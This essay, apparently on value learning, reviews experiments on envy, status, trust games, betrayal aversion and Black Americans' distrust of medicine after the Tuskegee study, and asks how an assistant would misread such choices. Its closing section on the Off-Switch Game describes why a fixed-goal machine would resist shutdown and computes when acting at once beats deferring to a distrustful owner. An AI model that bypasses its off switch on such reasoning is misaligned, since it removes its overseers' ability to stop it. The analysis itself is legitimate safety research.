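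Destroying money cost nothing, so even students with a weak wish to close the gap or get ahead should have done it. Envy was therefore rare among these students, at least towards a partner who had done nothing to become richer. Zizzo and Oswald's players had more reason for resentment, because they could see others receive gifts on the basis of their surnames.

Some people may have destroyed money because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Fleming and Zizzo (2015), in *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, gave people coupons worth money and let them destroy their own. About one in three did, even though they had nobody to envy or punish and, as Fleming and Zizzo stress, destroying the coupons couldn't directly benefit the experimenter. The best explanation is that people who are given an odd task assume they are supposed to do it.

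That figure is close to the rate of destruction in the wider research. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people destroyed others' money about 30 percent of the time when given the chance. The paper reports lower rates, between zero and about 16 percent, in games where only one side can do harm. People also destroy considerably less when they have something else to do, which suggests that some of them do it out of boredom.

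The experimenter's influence can also reduce destruction. In a study in Namibia that Jeon and Mago describe, 16 percent of people destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter what they had decided, compared with 30 percent when the experimenter could identify them but they didn't have to tell him in person. This influence explains how much money people destroyed better than it explains whose money they chose. A player who only wanted to please Zizzo and Oswald could have deleted anyone's money. The simpler reading is that people minded the unfairness, though the gifts themselves may have been a hint about whose money to delete.

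A learner that interpreted all this behavior as a desire for other people to lose money would be wrong about most of the players. Many would stop if they expected no attack, and others would stop if nobody had received an unfair gift. Harsanyi's rule might not help here either, because he counted resentment as a hostile preference, and a protest against unfairness can easily look like resentment.

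### Means, end, substitute or artefact

The results don't support one verdict on concern for rank, and a learner would need to treat them differently.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What a learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| People want to rank high in looks and praise, but much less in holidays | Rank is largely a means | Help with what the rank is for |
| About half of the people surveyed choose the lower income that puts them ahead | Unclear, and partly an artefact if the order of the options sways them | Ask in both orders and ignore answers that flip |
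| Customers pay for a platinum card and use it where others can see it | An end, or a means to clients and good treatment | Find out whom they hope to impress, and why |
| Strangers online pay a little for recognition | An end | Count the pride, and also the shame of those who do badly |
| Recalling a proud moment reduces demand for Armani | Partly a substitute for self-respect | Offer other sources of it |
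| Players destroy gifts that others didn't deserve | Fairness, with some influence from the experimenter | Don't infer envy |

There is real evidence that people want rank for its own sake, but the amounts they actually gave up for it are small. They gave up some cents for recognition from strangers and perhaps $15.50 a year for a card. The Harvard respondents said they would give up $50,000, but their choice was hypothetical.

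None of these experiments tested whether people who pay for rank are making a mistake. That would require comparing what they expected from the rank with what they got. For example, the bank could have asked its new platinum customers a year later whether anyone had noticed the card.

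## The trust game: expecting betrayal and disliking it

A woman refuses to lend money to an acquaintance. Like the homeowner who refused to pay the builder in advance, she may expect to lose her money, or she may mind being cheated so much that even a small risk puts her off. Say she gains 1 if the acquaintance repays her and loses L if he doesn't, where L covers the hurt of being cheated as well as the money. If she thinks he will repay with probability p, the loan is worth

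p − (1 − p) · L

to her, and she should lend only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows two lenders who both refuse.

| | Chance of repayment she expects | L | Chance she needs | Value of the loan by her estimate | Value if 95 percent repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Second lender | 0.9 | 30 | 0.97 | −2.1 | −0.55 |

If both women learned that 95 percent of such borrowers repay, the first would lend and the second still wouldn't. The first is mistaken about other people, and an assistant could help her by showing her the repayment records. The second is only slightly too pessimistic. She refuses because she minds a default so much, and an assistant that talked her into lending would leave her worse off. A learner that sees only the two refusals can't tell the women apart. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this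 result. Experimenters have tried to separate the two causes by controlling the odds, or what people know about the odds.

### The lowest odds people will accept

In a trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to a second player, who can then share the proceeds or keep most of them. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) used a version in which the first player could end the game at once with $10 each. If he trusted the second player instead, she could either share, leaving them with $15 each, or betray him, leaving her with $22 and him with $8. The players were anonymous and played only once, so she had no reputation to protect.

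Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for the lowest chance of a partner sharing at which they would trust one, because counting how many people trusted wouldn't have shown why the others refused. They compared each answer with the proportion of second players who had actually chosen to share. If the proportion was at least as high as the player's answer, the partner's choice decided the player's payoff. Otherwise the player received the $10.

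This procedure rewards honesty. A player who would trust at 40 percent but says 60 misses a gamble he wanted if the true figure is 50. In theory, his guess about the true figure shouldn't affect his answer, just as a guess about the price of a bicycle shouldn't affect the most he would pay for it.

Two other groups answered the same question about a lottery. For one group, a draw from an urn decided between the two outcomes, and a passive second person still received $15 or $22. For the other, there was no second person. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey and added the earlier American results, for a total of 833 participants.

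| What decides the outcome | Average lowest acceptable chance, 2004 | Six countries, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Chance, with a second person receiving money | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Chance, with no second person | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Someone who cared only about average winnings would have answered 0.29 each time, because he stood to gain $5 or lose $2. People wanted somewhat better odds when an urn decided the outcome and much better odds when a person did. Concern about the other person's money can't explain the difference between the first two rows, since the payoffs were identical. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute that difference to betrayal aversion.

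Their answers imply a rough price for betrayal. Count the $15 outcome as 1, the $8 outcome as 0 and the certain $10 as s. If betrayal costs a player b on top of the money, the lowest chance he will accept is

(s + b)/(1 + b)

Drawing from an urn involves no betrayal, so the lottery answer gives s = 0.32. An answer of 0.54 then means that b is about 0.48, or $3.35 if every dollar counts the same, so being betrayed would hurt more than losing the $2 it cost.

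The difference was largest in Oman, at 25 percentage points, and smallest in Brazil, at 8. In Brazil and China it could have been due to chance. The Brazilian result is surprising because surveys regularly rank Brazil among the least trusting countries in the world. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Brazilians, like the first lender, may trust so little because they expect little of others. If so, a learner that inferred from a country's low trust that its people hate betrayal would be wrong about Brazil.

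A learner could also be wrong about individuals. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, asked 56 students what odds they would need to take a chance on a person and on a lottery, and told them that both sets of odds came from the same pool of partners. Forty-five percent wanted better odds from the person, 23 percent wanted the same odds from both, and 32 percent wanted better odds from the lottery. The average difference was only 4 points. Some of the 32 percent may have found it hard to name a consistent figure, but a learner still shouldn't assume that a new user is betrayal averse. It also can't infer this from how she invests, because students who avoided risk in ordinary gambles were no more averse to betrayal than the rest.

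### Whether the difference comes from betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method assumes that people consider each possible figure separately, asking whether they would trust at 30 percent, at 31 percent and so on. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, doubt that many people do this. Players have to answer before they learn the true figure, so they are more likely to picture the whole gamble, including how likely they are to end up with each amount. Their guesses about the true figure would then affect their answers after all.

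The two groups also had to guess about different things. Trust game players could think about how other students would behave, while lottery players knew only that the experimenters had sealed a number in an envelope. People often dislike ambiguity, or not knowing the odds, and they may react to it differently when it concerns a person. Li and colleagues give numerical examples in which these factors produce the whole difference between the groups even though nobody minds betrayal.

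They then measured attitudes to ambiguity directly in an experiment. They asked players what known chance of winning a prize would be as good as a bet that won the same prize if an uncertain event happened. For example, a player might say that a 40 percent chance is as good as a bet that her partner will share, and also as good as a bet that he won't. One of the two must happen, so her figures should add up to 100. They add up to only 80, which shows that she dislikes the ambiguity, whatever she believes about her partner.

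Li and colleagues compared bets on nature, bets on what other people would do when no betrayal was possible, and bets on whether a partner would prove trustworthy. The possibility of betrayal made people less sensitive to the odds, as if they moved every estimate towards fifty-fifty, but it didn't make them more reluctant to bet.

This suggests a third kind of lender. Her L is 10, so she needs a 91 percent chance of repayment. She believes that 95 percent of borrowers repay but acts as if only 80 percent do, so she refuses to lend, although she is neither pessimistic nor especially afraid of betrayal. More records might not persuade her. It isn't clear that she is making a mistake, because Li and colleagues point out that many researchers consider it rational to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

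*Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) reviews other tests of whether betrayal itself matters. In one, by Butler and Miller, the extra caution disappeared or reversed when first players knew that their partners were choosing without knowing how the choice would affect anyone. This fits the idea that people mind bad intentions. But first players may also have expected an uninformed partner to choose more or less at random, which would have changed their beliefs about the odds too.

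Most studies that tell people the odds, and make those odds the same for trusting a person as for playing a lottery, find that betrayal aversion plays no significant part in trust. Engelmann and colleagues found that it mattered only to people who thought betrayal very unlikely, as the second lender does. Polipciuc's own experiments, which held beliefs constant, gave mixed results. Students were betrayal averse a month after joining new social groups, equally so towards members of their own group and of other groups. Seven months later, she found no betrayal aversion.

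The best evidence that people dislike betrayal itself comes from *What you don't know won't hurt you*, an experiment by Aimone and Houser. They kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. When investors could find out, they invested about a third less. Pessimism can't explain this, since the odds were the same either way. So some people probably dislike betrayal for its own sake, although much of the 22 points in the first American study may come from guesses and ambiguity.

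If the second lender is hurt by knowing she was cheated, an assistant could help her without changing her mind. It could put her money into a pool of many loans and report only the average return, so she would never learn who had cheated her. But this might make borrowers less honest. Aimone and colleagues describe an experiment in which second players betrayed their partners much more often when the partners wouldn't know, perhaps because they no longer worried about hurting anyone's feelings. Dislike of betrayal may therefore protect people who don't feel it themselves, which is a reason not to treat it as a weakness to work around.

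### Why distrust hides the evidence against itself

The first lender could correct her mistake by making loans and seeing them repaid, but the mistake stops her from lending.

People can fall into this position through bad luck. Suppose a lender also needs a 67 percent chance of repayment and has been repaid on three loans out of four. She expects 75 percent of borrowers to repay, so she makes another loan. If the borrower defaults, her record falls to three out of five, or 60 percent, and she stops. If the true rate is 80 percent, this happens to one in five such lenders on the next loan, and because they no longer lend, they never find out that they were wrong to stop. A lender who is too optimistic keeps lending and soon learns from her losses. So even if people start out equally likely to expect too much or too little of others, those who expect too little are more likely to stay wrong.

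Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. One group learned how a stranger had behaved only if they had trusted him, as usually happens in life. A second group learned how every stranger had behaved, and a third received no feedback. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when they could earn money by guessing accurately. The second group became less cynical than the other two.

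PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that 120 participants watched 56 videos and expected 52 percent of the strangers in them to share, while 80 percent did. When participants received feedback on every stranger, their estimate rose to 71 percent, and they handed over their money 70 percent of the time. Much of their distrust was therefore a belief that evidence could change, though even full feedback left their estimate below the true rate.

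A learner that watches the first lender has the same gap in its data. It sees what happened to the loans she made, but not whether the borrowers she turned away would have repaid. If it also assumes that her beliefs are accurate, it will interpret her refusals as a strong dislike of lending and steer borrowers away from her, so she has even less chance to find out.

Whether an assistant should suggest a trial loan depends on which lender it is working for. The first lender expects to lose 0.5 on a trial, but if 95 percent of borrowers repay, each later loan brings her 0.85. The second would expect to lose 2.1 on the trial, and learning the true rate wouldn't change her decision. Finding out how the rejected borrowers behaved towards other lenders is safer, because it supplies the missing feedback without risking either lender's money. If the lender then starts to lend, her distrust was probably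 a belief, but if she doesn't, she could be like the second lender or the third.

The assistant could also look for direct evidence of what she believes. *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2018) reports that the usual survey questions about trust do measure how trustworthy people think others are. It also reports that trustworthy people trust more because they expect others to be like themselves, so a lender who always repays her own debts may expect the same of borrowers. Her own record is only a weak clue, since most people in these games share when trusted but expect only about half of the others to do the same.

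The assistant must also get the true rate right, and that rate varies a lot between situations. Four in five strangers shared in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, but only 29 percent did in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment in Boston, so a player there who expected half to share was too optimistic. One reason may be that betrayal seemed less serious in the Boston game, where a betrayed player still had $8, than in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, where he lost everything. In other cases people have had good reason to expect harm, as many Black Americans did after the Tuskegee syphilis study.

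Underestimating others might also be useful. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports an argument that people do it to avoid harmful mistakes, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". But a lender who knows her L has already allowed for the harm of a mistake, and if she also lowers her estimate, she counts that harm twice. With L at 2 and a true rate of 80 percent, a loan is worth 0.4 to her. If she lowers her estimate to 52 percent, she turns the loan down. The habit makes more sense for someone who can't judge how bad a betrayal would be for her.

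### Trusting out of respect

People trust strangers more often than their low opinion of them would predict. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe a game in which the first player can keep $5 or give it to a partner. If he gives it away, it becomes $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. In one study, players thought there was a 45 percent chance that their partner would return the $10, but wanted at least a 62 percent chance of winning before they would risk $5 on a lottery with the same prize. By comparing each player's two answers, the researchers worked out that only 30 percent should have handed over the $5, but 64 percent did.

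Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told 75 players the true odds that trust would be repaid. Each player then decided whether to trust an assigned partner and whether to bet on drawing a white ball from an urn at the same odds.

| Chance of doubling the $5 | Trusted the partner | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46 percent | 54% | 29% |
| 80 percent | 70% | 78% |

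With a 46 percent chance of winning, both gambles lose money on average, yet nearly twice as many people trusted the partner as bet on the urn. At 80 percent, the difference was small and could be due to chance. The better odds made people much keener to bet on the urn but only a little more willing to trust the partner. Li and colleagues also found that trust responded weakly to the odds, which they attribute to the difficulty of thinking about other people's trustworthiness. Dunning and colleagues think the players trusted out of politeness, because refusing to hand over the money implies that the partner is dishonest, and people hesitate to insult a stranger even anonymously.

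They tested this by making some partners flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. A player who kept the $5 was then not judging the partner's character, and players rated keeping it as less rude. The rate of trust fell from 67 to 44 percent, although the coin gave players slightly better odds than a free choice would have. Betrayal aversion predicts that trust would rise, because losing to a coin flip isn't a betrayal. Difficulty with the odds is not a good explanation either, because it would move people's estimates towards fifty-fifty, and their estimates in these games are usually close to that already.

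Players' feelings fit the same account. Across several studies, how tense or guilty they expected to feel about refusing explained 13 percent of the variation in trust. Their expectation of getting money back explained 9 percent, and their tolerance for risk explained 0.3 percent. Players said they would feel betrayed if their partner kept everything, but how betrayed they expected to feel didn't predict whether they trusted.

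Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that their findings and Bohnet and Zeckhauser's are both right, but about different situations. A player who states the odds he would accept is setting terms for partners in general, so he can demand high odds without offending anyone, whereas a player who has to say yes or no to a particular partner can't refuse without expressing distrust. In another of their studies, over 60 percent of players trusted a partner they had already been given, but only about 35 percent chose to trust when they would get a partner only if they did. The games also differed in what a refused partner received, which was $10 in Boston and nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's version. That difference seems to matter less, since Dunning and colleagues report that people trust just as often when the partner starts out with the same amount of money.

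A learner can therefore misread people who trust out of respect, much as it misreads people who refuse out of pessimism. A player who hands over $5 seems to believe his partner is at least 62 percent likely to return the money, when he may put the chance at 45 percent. An assistant that concluded he was trusting and began lending his money to strangers would be acting on a belief he doesn't hold.

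It is less clear whether the assistant should treat his politeness as something he values. Dunning and colleagues call this kind of trust an obligation rather than a preference, and in one study 41 percent of the people who trusted said they didn't want to or had mixed feelings about it. Their reluctance doesn't prove that they don't value being polite, because people also keep promises reluctantly and would be sorry to have broken them. But some people would rather avoid the obligation altogether. Dunning and colleagues cite an experiment outside a Boston department store, where a charity collector dressed as Santa Claus raised 70 percent more by asking shoppers directly, but 30 percent more shoppers left by a side door that had no collector.

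An assistant that handles requests for money also lets its owner avoid being asked in person. He might say yes to an acquaintance who asked him face to face, but be relieved if the assistant turned her down. If he is relieved, he wanted to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. If he is upset that she went away insulted, he cared about how she was treated, and the assistant should have taken that into account.

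## Distrust of doctors after the Tuskegee study

Many Black Americans who distrust doctors are thinking of a real betrayal, the Tuskegee study, whereas the players in the trust games knew nothing about the strangers they distrusted.

In 1932 the US Public Health Service set out to record the effects of untreated syphilis. It recruited 600 Black men in rural Alabama, 399 with the disease and 201 without. *US once withheld syphilis treatment from hundreds of Black men* (Gainty, 2024) recounts that the men thought doctors were treating them for "bad blood", a common name for various illnesses. They got placebos and inadequate care instead, even after penicillin became available in the mid-1940s. The study ended only in 1972, when a whistleblower's story reached the newspapers. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) reports that by then few of the men were alive, and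 dozens of their wives and children had caught syphilis.

*Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* reports that the Tuskegee researchers published updates on their findings, so other doctors could read about the study while it went on. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, adds that Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute and a veterans' hospital, helped to organise it, and that some of the men did receive penicillin.

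### What happened after 1972

News of the study reached the whole country at once, and much else changed in the 1970s, so simply comparing before and after would show little about its effect. Alsan and Wanamaker compared the change among Black men aged 45 to 74 after 1972 with the change among white men or Black women. They then checked whether the difference was larger closer to Tuskegee, where men were more likely to identify with the victims.

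Suppose that near Tuskegee, Black men make 1.0 fewer visits to the doctor each year after the disclosure, while white men make 0.2 more. Far away, Black men make 0.1 more visits and white men 0.3 more. The gap between Black and white men has grown by 1.2 visits near Tuskegee and by 0.2 far away, so the method attributes the remaining 1.0 to the disclosure.

For every 680 kilometres closer to Tuskegee, older Black men made an estimated 1.3 fewer visits a year relative to white men and about 1.0 fewer relative to Black women, equal to 20 to 30 percent of their earlier average. They went into hospital less often but stayed longer, which suggests that they waited until they were sicker. Their deaths from chronic disease also rose relative to the other groups. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that these men lost up to 1.5 years of life expectancy at age 45, about 35 percent of the gap between Black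 and white men in 1980.

The men don't seem to have come to distrust all health professionals, since their visits to the dentist did not fall. Black men who had never served in the armed forces, and so had probably seen less of doctors when young, cut back on doctor visits more than veterans did. Alsan and Wanamaker's explanation is that people with some experience of doctors had more evidence to weigh against the news of the study.

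Bayes' rule gives the same result. A man and a woman might both start with even odds that doctors deal honestly with people like them, and each piece of evidence they get might point the right way 80 percent of the time. The woman has a good experience in a maternity ward, which raises her estimate to 80 percent. When both hear about Tuskegee, her estimate falls to 50 percent and his falls to 20. He may now avoid doctors while she still sees them, but neither has reasoned badly.

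### Disputes over the estimates

In *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The Incidental Economist, 2016), Aaron Carroll doubts that news of the study would have affected Black men but not Black women, since the two groups presumably talked to each other about it. He also notes that a circle around Tuskegee includes most of the Deep South, where care could have worsened for other reasons, and that clinics may have turned Black men away.

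Alsan and Wanamaker tried to rule out a general southern trend. Within the South alone, the effect on deaths was slightly larger, but the effect on visits was no longer statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis of visits as if the Tuskegee study had taken place in each of the other states, and the actual location produced a larger effect than 92 percent of the alternatives. This test only partly rules out a regional trend, because places close to Tuskegee are also close to the rest of the Deep South. Bill Gardner, in The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, concludes that something happened in the Southeast around 1972, which may or may not have been the disclosure.

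The evidence on distrust is also incomplete. In a national survey, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were less likely to trust a doctor's judgement. With every several hundred kilometres closer, the gap widened by 9 percentage points relative to white men and 12 relative to Black women. But the survey had no questions about doctors until 1998, so nobody can say whether these men were already more distrustful before 1972.

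Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reassessed the data and rejected the finding on mortality, which he attributes to unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. He still considers it plausible that the Tuskegee study created distrust. The figure of 1.5 years is therefore too uncertain to use as a measure of the harm from distrust.

Carroll's point about clinics would matter for value learning even if it were wrong about Alabama. A man whom a clinic turned away looks the same in the attendance figures as a man who refused to go. A learner that assumed both men could have had an appointment would attribute the first man's absence to distrust.

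### The Oakland experiment

In *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman suggest that a more diverse medical profession may be the most promising way to improve trust among minorities. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) tested part of this idea in Oakland, California, in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* They recruited Black men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them a free health check and $50 for coming. Six Black doctors and eight white or Asian doctors took part, all of them male, and 637 men completed the study.

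Each man sat alone with a tablet, where he saw a photograph of his randomly assigned doctor and selected the services he wanted. He then met the doctor and could change his choices. The table gives the percentage of men with a non-Black doctor who chose each service, and the difference in percentage points for men with a Black doctor.

| Service | Non-Black doctor, from photo | Non-Black doctor, after meeting | Black doctor's lead, from photo | Black doctor's lead, after meeting |
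|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | 72% | +3 | +11 |
| Body mass index | 50% | 60% | +2 | +16 |
| Diabetes test | 37% | 42% | +5 | +20 |
| Cholesterol test | 35% | 36% | +1 | +26 |
| Flu shot (percentages are for men offered no payment) | 20% | 18% | −1 | +10 |

The meetings made a large difference, but the photographs made almost none. Because there were so few doctors, chance could explain the leads for blood pressure and body mass index. Chance would seldom produce leads as large as those for the other three services, which all involved a needle or a finger prick.

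A strong aversion to doctors of another race is unlikely. It should have put some of the men off when they saw the photographs, but it didn't, and they later rated both groups of doctors at about 4.8 out of 5. A milder preference could still have played a part, because ticking a box on a tablet committed the men to nothing, and a man may not notice how he feels about a doctor until the doctor is about to take his blood.

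Some men had false beliefs, such as that flu shots make people ill, and doctors often noted that a patient had refused at first and agreed after talking it over. But a lack of information can't fully explain the refusals, because the non-Black doctors explained the benefits too. They persuaded men to have their blood pressure taken but had almost no success with the cholesterol test. If Black doctors were just better at informing people, they should have made the most difference to men with the least schooling, but they didn't.

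Alsan and colleagues think that the men communicated better with the Black doctors. Patients were 10 percentage points more likely to bring up other health matters with a Black doctor, but this estimate is imprecise and the difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of 1,490 men, about half of each race picked a doctor of their own race as the most qualified. Nearly 65 percent of Black men and 70 percent of white men picked a doctor of their own race as the one who would understand their concerns.

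The most likely explanation for the men's apparent preference for a Black doctor is that they mostly wanted a doctor they could understand and believe. They learned something about the tests, but whether they believed it depended on who told them, especially when the test involved some risk. Distrust seems to have mattered, because among men who met a Black doctor, the 50 who said they would not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them were 14 percentage points more likely to accept the invasive services than those who trusted doctors completely.

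City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care*, an opinion piece, objects that 14 doctors can't represent the profession and that the study had no proper comparison group of non-Black patients. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the six Black doctors were more persuasive with everybody. Alsan and colleagues reply that 12 patients of other backgrounds were enrolled by mistake and accepted fewer invasive services from the Black doctors, but 12 people are too few to settle much. The random assignment does show that these particular doctors changed what patients chose, so many of the refusals weren't fixed. The study doesn't show how much healthier the men became, because nobody followed them up.

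The flu shot also shows how money can mislead a learner. Offering $10 raised the share of men who chose the shot on the tablet from about 20 to almost 50 percent. A learner might conclude that many men's objection to the shot was worth less than $10. But among men who had chosen the shot when offered money, 18 percent of those with a Black doctor and 26 percent of those with a non-Black doctor then declined it, many of them citing a medical reason. Black doctors also persuaded about a quarter of the men who had turned down the shot even with the payment.

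### Justified, accurate and worth its cost

One Oakland patient refused the flu shot because he was afraid of "being experimented on". Alsan and colleagues remark that he was right, because he was a subject in their experiment. His doctor could truthfully have said that the shot was a standard vaccine, but not that nobody was studying him.

Whether his fear was an error depends on which of three questions we ask. The first is whether people had good reason for the distrust when they formed it. A Black man in Alabama in 1972 surely did, since a government health service had lied to men like him for forty years and other doctors had let it continue.

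Whether distrust is accurate now depends on today's clinics, and we can't determine that from a history of Tuskegee. The historian Alice Dreger told Carroll that African Americans who distrust the health care system can see plenty of reasons around them without looking back 40 years. Accuracy can also differ from one belief to the next, since a hospital might store research samples securely but have a poor record on privacy. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People* lists worries that Black cancer patients have about giving samples for research, including whether researchers store the samples securely, whether drug companies gain the most, and whether leaked records could lead to someone losing a job or insurance.

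A patient's doubt about a treatment can turn out to be a doubt about fairness. According to *They don't care to study it*, Black patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, survive longer than white patients when they receive equitable care. A patient who doubts that treatment would help him is then wrong about the medicine, but he could be right that his hospital won't give him the care it gives other patients.

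The third question is whether the distrust does its holder more harm than good. The rule for the lenders in the trust game applies here too. Suppose a cholesterol test gives a man a benefit of 1 if the clinic treats him properly and a harm of 3 if it doesn't. He should accept the test if he thinks the chance of proper treatment is above 75 percent. If a drug trial gives him a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a harm of 30 if it doesn't, he should join only if he thinks the chance of it going well is above about 97 percent.

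Now suppose that the true chance is 95 percent, but he puts it at 70 and refuses both the test and the trial. He loses 0.8 on average by mistakenly refusing the test, but he is right to refuse the trial and would have done so with accurate beliefs. His exaggerated suspicion also persists, as in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, because a man who avoids doctors never learns how they would have treated him.

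### Distrust that benefits other people

A calculation made for one man leaves out how his distrust can help other people. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy defines distrust as the confident belief that others will not act as justice requires, and argues that it can protect minorities from tyranny, much as constitutional checks do. Her main example is Martin Luther King, who distrusted his white fellow citizens and turned to new forms of political action in the Birmingham Campaign. Public outcry over the Tuskegee study led to hearings and to the National Research Act of 1974, which also protects people who may never have distrusted a doctor.

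Krishnamurthy's argument works better for some distrustful acts than for others. Demanding an inquiry puts pressure on an institution, but quietly missing a blood pressure check puts hardly any pressure on it and mainly harms the man who misses it. Refusing to join a trial falls in between, since researchers who can't recruit Black patients have a reason to ask why.

*On the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), a reply by Erich Hatala Matthes, suggests that distrust may have democratic value apart from its results. Matthes prefers Katherine Hawley's account, on which we distrust people only over something they are committed to doing. A patient who distrusts the Public Health Service in this sense still holds that it owes him honest care. If he simply expected nothing from it, he would have given up that claim. A learner that tried to reduce his distrust might do so by lowering what he thinks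 doctors owe him, which would not be an improvement.

Who distrusts whom also matters. *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes distrust "from the bottom" as a justified reaction to a history of subjugation, and distrust "from the top" as a way for the powerful to protect their position. D'Cruz (*Featured Philosopher*, 2017) discusses unwarranted distrust that comes from prejudice. He cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, a Black man who would look over his shoulder for whatever had frightened a white passer-by, then realise that the passer-by was afraid of him.

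D'Cruz's remedy is what he calls humble trust. People who practise it doubt their own feelings of trust and distrust, stay curious about who might prove unexpectedly trustworthy, and try not to distrust people who don't deserve it. It is reasonable to ask this of a doctor who assumes that a Black patient won't take his pills, because the doctor risks little by being wrong. It is more to ask of the patient, whose health is at stake. *Skepticism*, a 2023 essay on distrust under oppression, argues that distrust can be necessary and still harm the person who feels it. The Oakland clinic made humble trust less risky by letting men change their choices after they had met the doctor.

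### Distrust that people inherit

Distrust can outlast everyone who had first-hand reasons for it. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined recent surveys with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each African ethnic group. People whose ancestors were raided most heavily trusted others less, including their own relatives and neighbours. This suspicion was useful during the slave trade, because some people sold acquaintances and even family members to the traders.

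Nunn and Wantchekon found that distrust depended more on a person's ancestry than on the history of the place where they lived. They could separate the two because many people no longer live where their ancestors did. Most of the descendants' distrust therefore seems to come from beliefs and norms that families pass on, rather than from living in places with worse governments and courts, where anyone would be wary.

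The evidence that people inherited distrust from Tuskegee is mixed. In Alsan and Wanamaker's survey data, adults who had been under ten in 1972 were not clearly more distrustful if they lived closer to Tuskegee. But *Memory of Tuskegee impacted vaccine uptake among Black Americans in the South* (2024) reports a University of Georgia study in which Black people near Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get COVID-19 vaccines. They may have learned caution from their elders, but poor access to clinics or bad experiences of their own could also explain the delay.

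Someone who inherits distrust may have no evidence for it and no idea where it came from. His great-grandparents were right to be suspicious, but that is not evidence about whether his neighbours would cheat him today. He may also value the distrust as part of his upbringing. Evidence about the neighbours could then change his expectations without changing how he wants to live.

### What a learner would get wrong

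Suppose an assistant manages appointments for a 60-year-old Black man who has declined a cholesterol test three times. If it treats his refusals as an expression of his values, it will stop offering the test and may infer that he cares little about his health. But in Oakland, 36 percent of men accepted this test after meeting a non-Black doctor, and about 62 percent did after meeting a Black one. The men were assigned to doctors at random, so the two groups presumably cared about their health about equally, yet for roughly a quarter of the men the decision depended on which doctor they met.

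If the assistant treats a distrustful patient's refusals of care as errors, it will send him facts about heart disease, which may not help if he has no reason to believe the sender. It will also discard information that other patients need. If people keep refusing care from one clinic, the clinic may be treating them badly, and an assistant that dismissed their refusals as mistakes would keep sending people there.

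The assistant would do better to estimate separately what the patient wants, what he expects from this clinic, and how the clinic actually treats patients like him. He probably wants to live a long time and doesn't want anyone to use him or lie to him. If the clinic treats such patients well, the assistant can tell him who will see his results and arrange for him to meet the doctor before he decides. If it doesn't, the assistant should look for another clinic, because the patient's distrust is correct and he still needs the test.

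An assistant shouldn't judge its success by how often a patient agrees to treatment. If it had learned only that Black doctors persuade more Black men, it could use those doctors to promote a bad treatment as easily as a good one. The Tuskegee study had help from Black-run institutions that local men may well have trusted.

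## A machine whose owner may switch it off out of distrust

The patient who avoids his clinic may also distrust the assistant that books his appointments, and switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working if its aim is to give its owner what she wants and it isn't sure what that is. It can then learn something about her wishes from her decision, though how much it learns depends on why she might switch it off.

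### What the machine gains by waiting

In the game, a robot considers a single action that is worth U to its owner. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. If she allows the action whenever U is positive and blocks it whenever U is negative, waiting is at least as good as anything the robot can do alone:

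E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the average result when someone who knows U decides, and the right side is the best average result the robot can get by deciding without knowing U. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the owner blocks the action when it is bad.

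Now suppose she distrusts the robot. She still blocks every bad action, but she also blocks a share q of the good ones, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − q). This falls below 0.2 once q exceeds two thirds.

| Share of good actions she blocks | Value of waiting | Chance that a blocked action was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 2/3 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 43% |

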